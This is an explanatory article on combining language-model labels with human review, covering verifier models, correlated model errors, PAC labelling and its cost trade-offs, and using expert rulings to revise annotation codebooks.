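A verifier is a second, usually much smaller, model that learns from examples to predict when the first model's label is wrong. In *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked a language model for a label and an explanation, then trained a verifier on features of the text, the label and the explanation. Megagon Labs' summary of the work lists 70 features of the text (such as its readability), 7 of the label (such as its probability) and 73 of the explanation (such as whether it sufficiently justifies the label). People then relabelled the items with the lowest verifier scores.

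The verifier was better at finding wrong labels than the label's probability alone, whether people were to check the 100, 200 or 300 lowest-scored items. This suggests that the text and the explanation contain information about errors that the probability doesn't. But the verifier needs training examples with human labels, and it may fail on kinds of post that those examples don't include.

Lyu and colleagues also trained a small model for their Wayfair images. It predicted whether Gemini would be right with reasoning, right without it, or wrong both ways, and sent people the images Gemini was likely to get wrong both ways. The final decisions were right 82.8% of the time, with people checking 21.7% of the images. Using stated confidence instead had given 82.0% accuracy with people checking 20.0%. The trained model therefore showed no clear gain in accuracy, but it saved 66% of the spending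 on reasoning, compared with 55% for stated confidence.

The trained model learned from 6,550 labelled images, which Wayfair already had because it requires human review before a launch. A team with 10,000 posts would have to label most of them to train a similar model. A verifier makes more sense when the data set is far larger or the labels already exist.

### Reading the reasoning as it happens

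Most of the signals described so far are available only after the model has produced a label, although the small model at Wayfair routes each image before Gemini processes it. *Trace-Aware Routing for Cost-Effective Human–AI Collaborative Labeling*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a router that uses the model's written reasoning, or trace, before the model finishes. The router was designed for tasks such as judging whether a generated image matches its description.

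After each step of reasoning, the router decides whether to let the model continue or hand the item to a person. Handing it over too early wastes human time on items the model would have got right, and waiting too long wastes computation. To stay within a fixed human budget, a scoring model prioritises items on which people and the language model are likely to disagree. The paper reports that this method is more accurate than several others for the same amount of human labelling.

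*Tracing the Traces* (Vilas et al., 2026) provides some separate evidence that the early part of a trace is informative. It found that signals in a model's internal calculations that help to pick out its better answers often appear early in its reasoning. Users of most commercial models can't see these calculations, and the study used the signals to choose between a model's answers rather than to call in people.

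Stopping early reduces computing costs, which are a small part of the total cost of labelling short posts. The saving matters more for long documents, images or models that reason at length. A reasoning trace also gives little warning of an error when the model reasons smoothly towards the wrong label.

### Trying the signals on the pilot

The pilot can show which signal suits a project, because the team already knows which of the model's labels disagree with people's. The 1,000-post pilot had 50 such errors. The team calculates each signal for every post, sorts the posts by that signal and counts the errors in the top 200. If 27 of the 50 errors are there, the signal catches 54% of them, with a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 67%. Small differences between signals are therefore weak evidence that one is better, and if two signals tie, the team should use the cheaper one.

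The team should also count the two kinds of error separately. A signal might find 18 of the 20 false alarms but only 9 of the 30 harmful posts the model missed. That also makes 27 errors, but most of the missed posts would go unread. When the missed posts matter most, the team can rank only the posts labelled harmless, starting with those that have the highest probability of "harmful".

The choice of a cut-off comes next, and some methods for setting one offer statistical guarantees.

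### Confident errors

Confident errors are wrong labels with low uncertainty scores, so routing leaves them in place.

Suppose the members of one forum start using the name of a vegetable as an ethnic insult. A model that has never seen this use will interpret an abusive post as a remark about cooking. Its stated confidence will be high, as will the probability it assigns to "not harmful". Ten runs and seven reworded prompts will probably give the same label, because the model lacks the same knowledge each time. Other models trained on similar text may also give that label.

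Models often share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same developer had more errors in common, as did pairs of accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed. Better models make fewer errors, but disagreement between them may expose a smaller share of the errors that remain.

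Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel of nine models was really worth:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always fail on the same items. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the result is 2.18 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. New wording and a different order of labels hardly changed the figure, and step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. Ambiguous sentences explain only part of this, because the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

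Confident errors can be common on hard material. In Ding's study, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its runs on about three-quarters of the graduate-level science questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Claude Opus 4.7, a newer model, was that consistent on 88% of a smaller set of questions and wrong on 36% of those. Some of the official answers may be wrong, and ordinary labelling is usually easier. But models from different companies also made the same errors. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as many as their general answer patterns would predict.

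More checks of the same kind don't solve the problem. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that a system which treats biased checks as independent can become almost certain of a wrong label. For example, suppose that 5% of labels are wrong, and that a checking model approves 90% of right labels and 20% of wrong ones. If three such checks are independent and all approve a label, the chance that it is wrong falls to 0.06%.

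Now suppose that two-fifths of the wrong labels come from a bias that the checkers share, so they approve those labels 90% of the time, just as they do right ones. After three approvals, the chance of an error is 2.1%, about 36 times the team's estimate. Further checks barely reduce it, because these wrong labels pass as often as right ones. Similarly, no cut-off on an uncertainty score can separate wrong labels from right ones that have the same score.

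When further checks can't tell the two cases apart, Yang and colleagues recommend switching to a different source of evidence, such as a fresh label or a final ruling from someone else. That only helps if the new source doesn't share the bias. Knowing where the shared errors cluster can help too. At Wayfair, both versions of Gemini failed the same rule only when it called for subjective judgement, such as whether the product was the main focus of the image. They never failed together on the six objective rules, such as whether the image contained a person. A team that finds a pattern like this in its pilot can send some of the posts that depend on the difficult rule to people, however confident the model is.

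This still leaves errors that the pilot was too small to contain or that come from new habits of speech, like the vegetable insult. To find them, people have to label some posts that no signal has flagged, which is the purpose of an audit sample.

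## Deciding how many items people should label

An uncertainty score puts the items in order, and the team then has to decide how many of them people will label. Each human label costs money and may remove an error, but the return falls quickly as people work down the list. Suppose a model has labelled 10,000 items and the team has sorted them from least to most uncertain. At $1 per human label, the costs might look like this:

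| Items | Model's error rate | Errors | Human cost per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 4,000 | 1% | 40 | $100 |
| Next 3,000 | 6% | 180 | $17 |
| Last 3,000 | 30% | 900 | $3.33 |

The model is wrong on 11.2% of the items. If the team accepts an error rate of 10%, people need to label only the 400 most uncertain items. A 5% limit requires about 2,070 human labels, a 2% limit about 3,330, and a 1% limit 5,000.

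One way to choose the limit is to estimate how much a wrong label costs the project. If each one costs about $10, it is worth paying people to label only the last 3,000 items.

All of this assumes that the team knows the error rate in each part of the list, but it has to estimate those rates from a sample, which also costs money.

### Why a fixed cut-off is unreliable

A common shortcut is to send people every item above a fixed uncertainty, such as 10%. Even if the uncertainty scores are perfectly calibrated, the team can't predict the number of errors from the cut-off alone. The items below it could have an average error rate anywhere between 0% and 10%, depending on how close their scores are to the cut-off.

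Real confidence scores are also calibrated differently from one model to the next. In Ibrahim and Zaki's tests on social-science tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 gave 19% of its labels a confidence of at least 90% on the median task, and 95% of those labels were correct. GPT-5.6 Luna gave 86% of its labels that much confidence, but only 64% of those were correct.

The same confidence cut-off can also give very different accuracy for one model on different tasks. Ibrahim and Zaki tested Jev, a "decision model" that returns only a probability for each permitted label. On figurative language, the labels Jev gave with at least 90% confidence were right 97.5% of the time. On empathy in peer-support conversations, 78% of its labels met that cut-off, but only 38% of those were right, hardly better than its accuracy on the whole task.

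### How PAC labelling works

PAC labelling (short for "probably approximately correct") starts from the error limit and finds a cut-off to match. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, state its guarantee as follows:

(1/n) Σ 1{Ỹᵢ ≠ Yᵢ} ≤ ε, with probability at least 1 − α

Here n is the number of items, Ỹᵢ is the final label of item i, and Yᵢ is the label an expert would give it. The term 1{Ỹᵢ ≠ Yᵢ} is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. With ε and α both set to 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that at most 5% of the final labels are wrong.

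The procedure has six steps:

1. The team chooses ε and α.
2. The model labels every item and gives each label an uncertainty score.
3. People label m items drawn at random from the whole collection. These are the calibration labels.
4. For each possible cut-off, the team counts the calibration items below it that the model got wrong. It divides that count by m and calculates an upper confidence bound on the result.
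5. The team raises the cut-off from the bottom of the list and stops when the bound first exceeds ε.
6. People label every item at or above the cut-off. Below it, the model's labels stand, except that calibration labels replace the model's where they exist.

For step 4, the simplest bound is

p̂ + 1.645 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / m)

where p̂ is the count divided by m, and 1.645 is the value for 95% confidence. The division is by the whole calibration sample, including items above the cut-off, because the limit applies to the whole data set.

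The team can try thousands of cut-offs without correcting for the number of attempts, because only one of them can cause a failure. As the cut-off rises, the model keeps more items, so the true number of errors can only go up. At some cut-off, it first exceeds the limit. The procedure can fail only by going past that cut-off, which requires the bound there to be below the limit while the true error is above it. A 95% bound is wrong in this way at any given cut-off at most 5% of the time.

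The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or the uncertainty score is poor. With a poor score, the bound reaches the limit sooner, so people label more items.

It depends on the calibration items being a random sample and on the team fixing the model, prompt and score beforehand. If the team used its pilot to choose between prompts or uncertainty signals, it needs new calibration items, because the chosen combination may have done well on the pilot partly by luck.

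### A worked example

For the 10,000 items in the first table, the team uses a 5% error limit, 95% confidence and 1,000 calibration labels. It sorts the calibration items by uncertainty and counts the model's errors, starting with the least uncertain item. After 39 errors, p̂ is 0.039 and the upper bound is 4.91%. The 40th error raises the bound to 5.02%, so that item's uncertainty becomes the cut-off.

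In a typical draw, the 40th error comes about 7,590 items from the bottom of the full list. People then label the 2,410 or so items at or above that point. About 240 of these were already labelled in the calibration sample. The other 760 calibration labels went to items that would otherwise have been left to the model, so people label about 3,170 items in total.

The model has to label all 10,000 items so that the team can rank them. At 1 cent per model label, that adds $100 to every plan that uses the model.

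| Plan | Human labels | Total cost | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model labels everything | 0 | $100 | 1,120 |
| Perfect knowledge of the error rates | 2,070 | $2,170 | 500 |
| PAC labelling | 3,170 | $3,270 | About 360 |
| People label everything | 10,000 | $10,000 | 0, if people make no mistakes |

Not knowing the error rates costs about $1,100 here. Part of that money buys extra accuracy, because the cut-off includes a safety margin and the calibration labels correct some of the model's errors.

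With a smaller calibration sample, people label fewer items on average but more in unlucky draws. With 300 labels, the bound passes 5% at the 10th error, and people label about 2,880 items in a typical draw. In the unluckiest 5% of draws, they label at least 3,800, compared with about 3,450 for a sample of 1,000. The simple formula is also less accurate with so few errors. Even with 1,000 labels, an exact binomial bound would stop at the 39th error, which adds about 30 human labels.

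Real prices can be much lower. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, 530 human labels cost $44, or about 8 cents each, and 25,000 model labels cost $29, or about a tenth of a cent each. At those prices, PAC labelling would cost about $275 for the 10,000 items, and having people label them all would cost $830.

The study also gives a reason to doubt that a strict error limit is worth paying for. It compared classifiers trained on the 25,000 model labels with classifiers trained on a full set of human labels that cost $316. Three of the four types of classifier did better with the model labels. A team that only wants to train a classifier may do better with many cheap labels, even if a larger share of them are wrong.

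### Results on text

Candès and colleagues tested PAC labelling on three text tasks with GPT-4o, using its stated confidence as the uncertainty score. They ran each experiment 1,000 times with a 5% limit. For PAC labelling, the table shows the error level that 95% of the runs stayed within. "Spared" means the share of items that experts didn't have to label.

| Task | GPT-4o alone: error | Fixed 10% cut-off: error | Fixed 10% cut-off: spared | PAC labelling: error | PAC labelling: spared |
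|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | 37.7% | 3.0% | 18% | 4.1% | 14% |
| Stance on global warming | 24.8% | 10.1% | 63% | 4.6% | 28% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 7.1% | 50% | 3.8% | 18% |

PAC labelling kept the error within the limit on all three tasks, while the fixed cut-off exceeded the limit on two, reaching twice the permitted error on one of them. On the third task, political bias, the fixed cut-off stayed within the limit and required people to label fewer items than PAC labelling did, but the team couldn't have known that in advance.

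The runs in the table used a stricter bound than the simple formula gives. With the simple formula, the method saved 16% to 32% of the labels, but the 95th-percentile error across runs rose to between 5.2% and 5.9%.

The savings are small, and on misinformation they are smaller than random assignment could have achieved. If the team had known in advance that GPT-4o was wrong on 18.6% of those items, it could have given the model a random 27% of them and expected an overall error of 5%. PAC labelling reduced the number of items people had to label by only 18%. GPT-4o's confidence was a poor guide to which labels were wrong, and the calibration sample and safety margin added more human labelling than ranking items by confidence saved.

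A better uncertainty score reduces the number of items people need to label. Candès and colleagues grouped the news articles into five clusters by how liberal or conservative their source was, then used a small labelled sample to adjust GPT-4o's confidence within each cluster. This raised the share of articles that people did not need to label from about 14% to 17%.

When articles were labelled for political bias, PAC labelling reduced the number of expert labels needed by 14% with GPT-4o alone and 8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone. The reduction was 42% with a router trained to choose between the two models' labels for each article.

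The router is trained to minimise the number of items whose uncertainty is above the cut-off, because those items go to people. It doesn't simply choose the model that is more likely to be right, since a model that was always right but always had high uncertainty scores would still leave people to label every item, making it useless to PAC labelling. The router also learns a new uncertainty score, so some of the gain may come from the better score and not from having a second model. Training it requires a separate set of fully labelled items, which a small project might not be able to obtain.

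GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are now old, and a model that makes fewer errors leaves less for people to correct. How much this helps depends on the task. On misinformation items from the same source, the best of the 19 current language models that Ibrahim and Zaki tested had a macro-F1 of 83.9, which probably means an error rate of about 16%, only slightly below GPT-4o's. On a task similar to labelling political bias, the best current model scored 82.6, which suggests fewer than half as many errors as GPT-4o made. PAC labelling would probably save people from labelling many more items on the second task than on the first.

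### Two cut-offs and three kinds of labeller

*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to a fast model, a slower model that reasons before answering, and a human expert. The fast model labels items below the lower of two cut-offs, the reasoning model labels those between the cut-offs, and experts label the rest. The team uses a calibration sample to calculate an upper bound on the error for many pairs of cut-offs, then chooses the cheapest pair whose bound is within the limit.

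The costs can vary from item to item. In the main experiments, Zeng and colleagues used two small versions of Qwen3. They measured a model's cost by the number of tokens it generated and counted each expert label as 32,768 tokens, the most a model could generate. The table shows the saving compared with having experts label everything, with a 5% limit and token probabilities as the uncertainty score. The last column shows the better result from PAC labelling with just one of the models.

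| Data set | Fast model right | Reasoning model right | HyPAC saving | One model and experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 92.7% | 97.6% | 86.5% | 75.3% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.8% | 96.0% | 78.5% | 70.9% |
| MATH-L5 (harder mathematics) | 91.1% | 94.7% | 72.6% | 63.0% |
| MMLU-Redux (exam questions) | 79.8% | 81.6% | 49.4% | 49.0% |
| Zebra-Logic (logic puzzles) | 79.1% | 89.0% | 46.1% | 45.4% |

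The headline result, a 78.51% cost reduction on MATH-500, comes from a favourable case. The reasoning model alone got 4% of the questions wrong, so it was within the 5% error limit before any expert took part. The problems also have a single correct answer that anyone with the solution can check. Neither is true of a task such as judging whether an article is biased. On the exam questions and logic puzzles, where the models made more errors, the saving was below 50% and the second model added less than a percentage point.

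The reported saving also leaves out the calibration labels. Zeng and colleagues used 300 of the 500 questions in MATH-500 for calibration, and experts labelled about 270 of those. The reported saving applies to the other 200. Across all 500 questions, the saving would be at most about 37%. On a much larger data set, the calibration labels would be a small part of the total, so the saving would be closer to the reported one.

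The price of expert labels also matters. At the rate Zeng and colleagues quote for a larger Qwen model, 32,768 tokens cost about 0.2 yuan, or 3 US cents. When an expert label costs that little, using a reasoning model can waste money. On the logic puzzles, using the reasoning model's stated confidence to decide what experts should label cost 22% more than having experts label everything, because the team paid for the reasoning and still had to pay for most of the expert labels.

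At $1 per human label, the difference in price between models hardly matters. Ibrahim and Zaki used Jev's labels when it was at least 80% confident and sent the remaining items to Gemini 3.8 Flash. This almost matched Gemini's accuracy at 56% of its cost, but on 10,000 items it would save only about $4, the price of four human labels. A team should choose the model that leaves the least work for people, unless the items are long or people's time is very cheap.

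HyPAC's guarantee is also less secure than PAC labelling's. PAC labelling uses one cut-off and can go wrong only by passing a single point on the list, whereas HyPAC uses two, so many pairs can have errors just over the limit. The search may choose any of these pairs whose error the sample underestimates, and the published proof doesn't deal with this properly. On MATH-500, the error averaged 4.0% over 100 runs with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so some runs probably exceeded 5%, although 200 test questions give only a rough measure.

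### Limiting errors among the model's own labels

PAC labelling limits the error rate of the whole data set. Human labels lower that rate, so the error rate among the model's labels alone can be higher than the limit. In one test with a 10% limit, an image model mislabelled 40% of all images, and 12.9% of the labels PAC labelling kept from it were wrong.

*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) offers an alternative that limits the error rate among the model labels a team accepts. It suits a team that plans to use those labels on their own or can't afford to have people label the remaining items.

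The method compares each new label with the calibration labels the model got wrong. For each item, it calculates p, roughly the share of those wrong labels that had lower uncertainty. It then accepts labels in order of p, and takes as many as it can while

p × m × (n₀ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α × j

Here n is the number of calibration items, n₀ is the number the model got wrong, m is the number of remaining items, j is the number of labels accepted so far, and α is now the permitted error rate. The left side estimates how many wrong labels the team has accepted.

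In the running example, the model gets about 112 of the 1,000 calibration items wrong, which suggests about 1,016 errors among the other 9,000. If the team has accepted 6,300 labels and p has reached 0.2, about 203 of those labels, or 3.2%, are wrong. This is below a 5% limit, so the team can accept more. With perfect knowledge, the model could label 7,520 of the 10,000 items under this limit and 7,930 under PAC labelling, where 6.3% of its labels would be wrong.

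Huang and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions with a 10% error limit. Qwen3-32B was wrong on 21% of general exam questions, and the method accepted 72% of its answers. Llama-3.1-8B was wrong on 40% of medical questions, and the method accepted 21% of its answers. In both cases, the error rate among accepted answers averaged almost exactly 10%.

The method limits only the average error across runs, whereas PAC labelling limits the error in 95% of individual runs. With 1,000 calibration labels, the error on the exam questions went over 10% in 48% of runs, but it stayed below 11.4% in nine runs out of ten. With 100 calibration labels, nine runs out of ten stayed below 13.9%. A team that can't tolerate going over the limit should aim for a lower one or use PAC labelling.

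### When some items take longer than others

So far, every human label has cost the same. In practice, a long post takes longer to read than a short one, and some annotators work faster than others. Kariyakaranage and Athuraliya (2026), in *CAL-Log*, estimate the time an item will take as

C = a + b × log(1 + L)

where L is the length of the text, a is the fixed time it takes to switch to a new item and b depends on how fast the annotator reads. The logarithm reflects the fact that people skim long texts. On this model, a 500-word text takes about 1.6 times as long as a 50-word one. The system updates a and b for each annotator from the times it records, because even trained experts can differ in speed by a factor of two.

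A team can then rank items by the chance of an error divided by the time a person needs to label them. Suppose a 50-word post takes 30 seconds and has a 20% chance of being mislabelled, while a 500-word post takes 48 seconds and has a 30% chance. Labelling posts like the first removes 0.40 errors per minute, compared with 0.38 for posts like the second, so the two are about equally worth a person's time. If the team assumed labelling time rises in proportion to length, its estimate for the long post would be only 0.06 errors per minute, and people would rarely be given posts like it.

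Kariyakaranage and Athuraliya's system chooses training examples for a classifier, and they tested it with simulated annotators. With their system, the classifier reached its target score after 38 minutes of simulated work, compared with 127 minutes with a well-known method that ignores labelling time. But a version that assumed time was proportional to length needed only 32 minutes, and the simulation calculated times in nearly the same way. The experiment supports taking time into account but is weak evidence for the logarithm. A team would do better to time its annotators during the pilot.

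PAC labelling still works with a ranking like this, because its proof holds for any score the team fixes in advance. But the remaining errors will tend to be in long texts, which matters if long and short texts differ in ways relevant to the project.

### What the guarantee leaves out

**Rare labels.** A limit on overall error, like overall accuracy, can hide missed posts when a label is rare. PAC labelling lets the team count errors differently. If 500 of 10,000 posts are harmful, the team could count only the harmful posts that the model misses and limit those to 0.5% of all posts, or 50.

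That takes a larger calibration sample. If 1,000 calibration labels contain no missed posts, the simple formula gives an upper bound of zero, which is wrong. An exact bound gives 0.3%, and it rises above 0.5% if the sample contains two missed posts.

The error rate can be well above the limit in one part of the data and below it elsewhere. When Huang and colleagues applied a 10% limit to exam questions, the overall error rate met it, but the rate for machine learning questions did not. Running the method separately for each subject brought all three subjects they examined within the limit. PAC labelling can be run the same way, but each group then needs its own calibration sample, so ten groups with 300 labels each would need 3,000 human labels before the main work began.

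No version of PAC labelling can guarantee that a particular post has the right label. *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which applies similar methods to choosing between fast and slow models, notes that guarantees are possible for groups of inputs but not for every individual input.

**New data.** The guarantee covers the collection from which the team drew its calibration sample. If new posts keep arriving, the model may do worse on them. Huang and colleagues tested this by calibrating on ordinary photographs and labelling artificially brightened ones. The model's accuracy fell from 73% to as low as 53%, but the error rate among accepted labels rose only from about 10% to 12%. Brightening is a fairly mild change, however. A team that labels a continuing stream should draw new calibration items regularly, partly to catch new slang.

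**Expert mistakes.** All these methods treat the expert's label as the truth, so they limit disagreement with experts rather than actual errors. If the experts would mislabel 3% of the items, a data set that meets a 5% limit could have errors in up to 8% of its labels. Expert mistakes in the calibration sample also distort the cut-off. When an expert wrongly rejects a correct model label, the model appears less accurate than it is, and people label more items than they need to. When the expert and the model make the same mistake, the error isn't counted, and the model labels more items than it should.

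## Edge cases and the use of expert judgement

Methods for deciding how much of the work people should do assume that every item has a right label and that an expert knows it. This is true of many items that models get wrong. But sometimes the codebook has no rule that fits the item, or people understand the rule and still disagree. Each of these problems needs a different kind of help.

### Three reasons to ask a person

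Some items have a settled answer that the model gets wrong. *WhoSaidIt*, Duolingo's data set of sentences labelled by what they reveal about the speaker, includes "Je suis végétarienne, comme ma mère" (I'm a vegetarian, like my mother). The feminine ending shows that the speaker is female, so anyone who reads French can correct the label if the model gets it wrong.

Other items are hard to label because the codebook doesn't cover them. The Duolingo team also had to decide how to label "I was vegetarian 10 years ago". The answer depends on what the label is for, so knowing more about English or diets doesn't help. The sentence might count in a study of who has ever tried the diet, but not in a study of what people eat now.

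On some items, annotators disagree because their values or experience differ. This is common in preference labelling, where annotators choose the better of two answers to a prompt. Their choices train a reward model that scores answers, and the developer trains a chatbot to score well. One prompt in *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer rejects all physical discipline and the other lists some methods, so two careful annotators can choose differently without either making a mistake.

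An uncertainty score can't distinguish these cases, since models may disagree on any of them. A better way is to have two or three people label the item separately and write down their reasons. If they agree with each other but not with the model, the model is probably wrong. If they interpret a rule differently, the rule needs to be clearer. If they interpret it the same way but disagree about what matters, a clearer rule may not resolve the disagreement.

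Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, estimate how much of a model's error comes from the task itself. Once a project has reference labels, two qualified people who had no part in making them label a small sample, using the model's instructions. If these people get a share h of the items wrong and the model gets a share m wrong, the part of the model's error rate due to the task is

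h / (h + m) × m

If people are wrong on 10% of items and the model on 30%, the method attributes 7.5 of the model's 30 percentage points of error to the task and 22.5 to the model. The researchers designed the method for ordered scales, and they run it separately for one-step errors and larger ones. It is only a rough guide, because it doesn't check whether the people and the model went wrong on the same items. When their error rates are equal, it always attributes half of the model's errors to the task.

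### Knowledge that models lack

Xu and colleagues hypothesize that better models reduce their own errors more than the errors due to the task. If so, people will have fewer settled answers to correct over time. The choice of model already makes a large difference. On the "female" label in *WhoSaidIt*, DeepSeek V3 had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 67.0 out of 100, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 93.3 with the same rules. A team should try a stronger model before hiring people to fix errors like these.

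Models can still be far behind people in specialist work, as Ke and colleagues found with medical terms. AI companies also pay a lot for expertise. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that rate for a civil rights attorney. Mercor, a company that sells training data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is an average of about $133 each a day.

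Much of this money pays for standards as well as facts. A Chinese news feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), describes a Mercor project in which several hundred people wrote questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed lists of what made those answers ideal. Each task took hours. A computer can check whether code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies pay professionals to write one. The spending shows that companies value this expertise, but it doesn't show how much the expertise improves their models.

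Models may need more human help with languages that have little training text, but qualified people for these languages can also be hard to find. A panel of models that checked translations from Pali caught nearly all the faulty passages but often misjudged how serious the faults were. Duolingo's original data covered 22 languages, but its team had the resources to recheck only 11, all widely spoken, with one annotator each.

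Local knowledge can also conflict with the need for consistent labels. In some countries a sentence about driving suggests an adult speaker, but in others teenagers can drive. In such cases the Duolingo guidelines followed an average pattern across languages, so a label consistent with the rest of the data set could still look wrong to a local reader.

Kath and colleagues note that new slang and coded hate speech can spread faster than moderators can label examples. They suggest using models to generate more examples, but somebody has to notice the new usage first. On a forum where a vegetable's name has become an ethnic insult, one regular member could explain the usage in a sentence, and with that sentence in the codebook, a model could probably label most of the posts. New usages will keep appearing, so some of this work will remain, but each one may need only a little of a person's time.

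### Gaps in the codebook

When the codebook has a gap, a better model may make a more sensible guess about what the team wants, but the team still has to decide. Some of these decisions are hard to guess. For example, *WhoSaidIt* counts a speaker who eats eggs as a meat-eater. When the researchers removed the detailed rules from the prompt, GPT-4.1's F1 score on that label fell from 85.7 to 51.7. Its score also fell on seven of the other eight labels.

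Rules for chatbots also have gaps. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 prompts that force a choice between two values. In one, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. The researchers compared five OpenAI models' answers with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Three models, including one of those five, judged the answers by majority vote.

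All five answers broke the rules on 1.1% of randomly chosen prompts and on 5.1% of the prompts where the OpenAI models disagreed most. When very different answers all break the rules, the rules may contradict each other, and the researchers found cases where they do. But disagreement between models is only weak evidence of a contradiction, because at least one answer followed the rules on about 95% of the disputed prompts. Agreement among the judges, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.42, partly because they interpreted the wording of the rules differently.

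*Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that conflicting or incomplete principles give annotators a lot of discretion when they rank answers. Each annotator in effect sets a policy that nobody else knows. Annotators should therefore flag gaps instead of guessing. At Duolingo, annotators flagged borderline sentences, the team discussed them, and recurring problems led to new rules in a shared document. A senior expert settled the disputes found in later checks and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

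### The tutoring study

Rulings are slow to collect if experts have to read thousands of ordinary items to find the difficult ones. He and colleagues tested whether they could use disagreement between models to find those items. Their project labels what tutors do in online maths lessons, using 29 labels such as "giving a hint", plus "none". Two experts, both experienced maths teachers with doctorates, had a first codebook by January 2026. They revised it until July and agreed labels for 4,032 tutor utterances in that time.

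For the experiment, the researchers went back to the January codebook. Six models from different companies used it to label 6,595 new utterances. The models disagreed most about labels such as "revoicing" and "restating", and least about telling a student that an answer was correct. The researchers picked out disputed utterances, mainly by vote entropy, and tried three ways of using the experts' time:

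- **Editing.** GPT-5.6 Sol read the disputed utterances, with the six models' labels and reasons, and rewrote the codebook. The experts accepted, rejected or edited its changes to 12 of the labels.
- **Answering questions.** GPT-5.6 Sol looked for recurring ambiguities in 12 other labels and wrote six questions about each, such as how to label a turn that does several things at once. It then revised the codebook using the experts' answers.
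- **Labelling with reasons.** Each expert labelled 60 disputed utterances and explained every choice, without seeing the models' labels. GPT-5.6 Sol revised the codebook using the labels and explanations.

The six models then labelled the experts' 4,032 utterances with each version of the codebook. The researchers combined the models' labels in eight ways and averaged the results. The table shows the best version of each method. The last column gives the F1 score on the ten labels that the models had disagreed about most.

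| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy | F1 on disputed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| January codebook | | 53.4% | 29.5 |
| Rewritten by the model alone | None | 53.1% | 32.3 |
| Experts edit the model's rewrite | 0.9 hours | 53.7% | 34.6 |
| Experts answer questions | 3.0 hours | 60.5% | 52.6 |
| Experts label with reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% | 56.8 |
| Experts' own July codebook | About 300 hours | 57.8% | 42.9 |

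The 300 hours are the experts' own estimate and include all their labelling and discussion.

Labelling with reasons worked best. A ruling can be worth more than a corrected label because it can be used to revise the codebook, which applies to every utterance. The experts made 120 judgements, so correcting those labels alone would have fixed less than 2% of the 6,595 utterances. If the gain of 11.5 percentage points also held for that collection, the revised codebook would produce about 760 more correct labels, and more still in a larger data set. Even at $400 an hour, the experts' time would have cost about $2,250.

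Editing probably failed because the model could detect that two labels overlapped but had no information about which one the experts wanted to cover the disputed cases. The project's preliminary tests support this explanation. The two experts initially disagreed on 336 of 825 early utterances. When two copies of GPT-4o started from the experts' original labels and debated these cases, they reached the experts' eventual decision only 52% of the time. Three automatic ways of revising the codebook without expert labels all made it worse.

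Editing is also a weak way to draw out what experts know. Experts can easily approve a plausible definition, but they have to make a decision when they label a real utterance, and explaining that decision turns it into a rule. One expert finished editing in 26 minutes and changed only 223 words. The explanations also covered more of the codebook. The experts could choose any label, and their explanations for the 120 utterances led to revisions of 24 entries.

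However, the comparison between methods wasn't entirely fair. Editing took less than a third of the time labelling took and covered different labels, including the four most disputed. The experts also edited first and labelled last, with a week or two between tasks. One of them said that their understanding had grown over time and changed the quality of their responses, so labelling may have done better partly because it came last.

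The comparison with the July codebook needs even more caution. The experts had already spent six months learning the task, so the 2.8 hours measure how quickly they could pass on what they knew. A team without that experience might do much worse. The experts also never revisited labels they had already agreed on, so some of the 4,032 test labels may follow older rules that the July codebook had replaced. Because the same two experts supplied the explanations and the test labels, the study shows that the new codebook captured their judgement, but not whether other experts would share it.

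This was one project with two experts, and even with the best codebook the models mislabelled more than a third of the utterances. The results reasonably support having experts label disputed items and explain their choices, but they are weak evidence that a few hours can replace months of work on a codebook.

### When people reasonably differ

More rulings won't always make people agree. *Diverging Preferences* examined two collections of preference labels, with several annotators for each pair of answers. Annotators favoured different answers in 39% of the 10,000 pairs in one collection and 24% of the 12,000 in the other. The researchers sorted a sample of these disagreements by cause. Errors in the answers played a part in only 14% of the sample from the first collection and 24% from the second. The most common cause was the length of the answers. For example, when asked whether a gold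 or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53.

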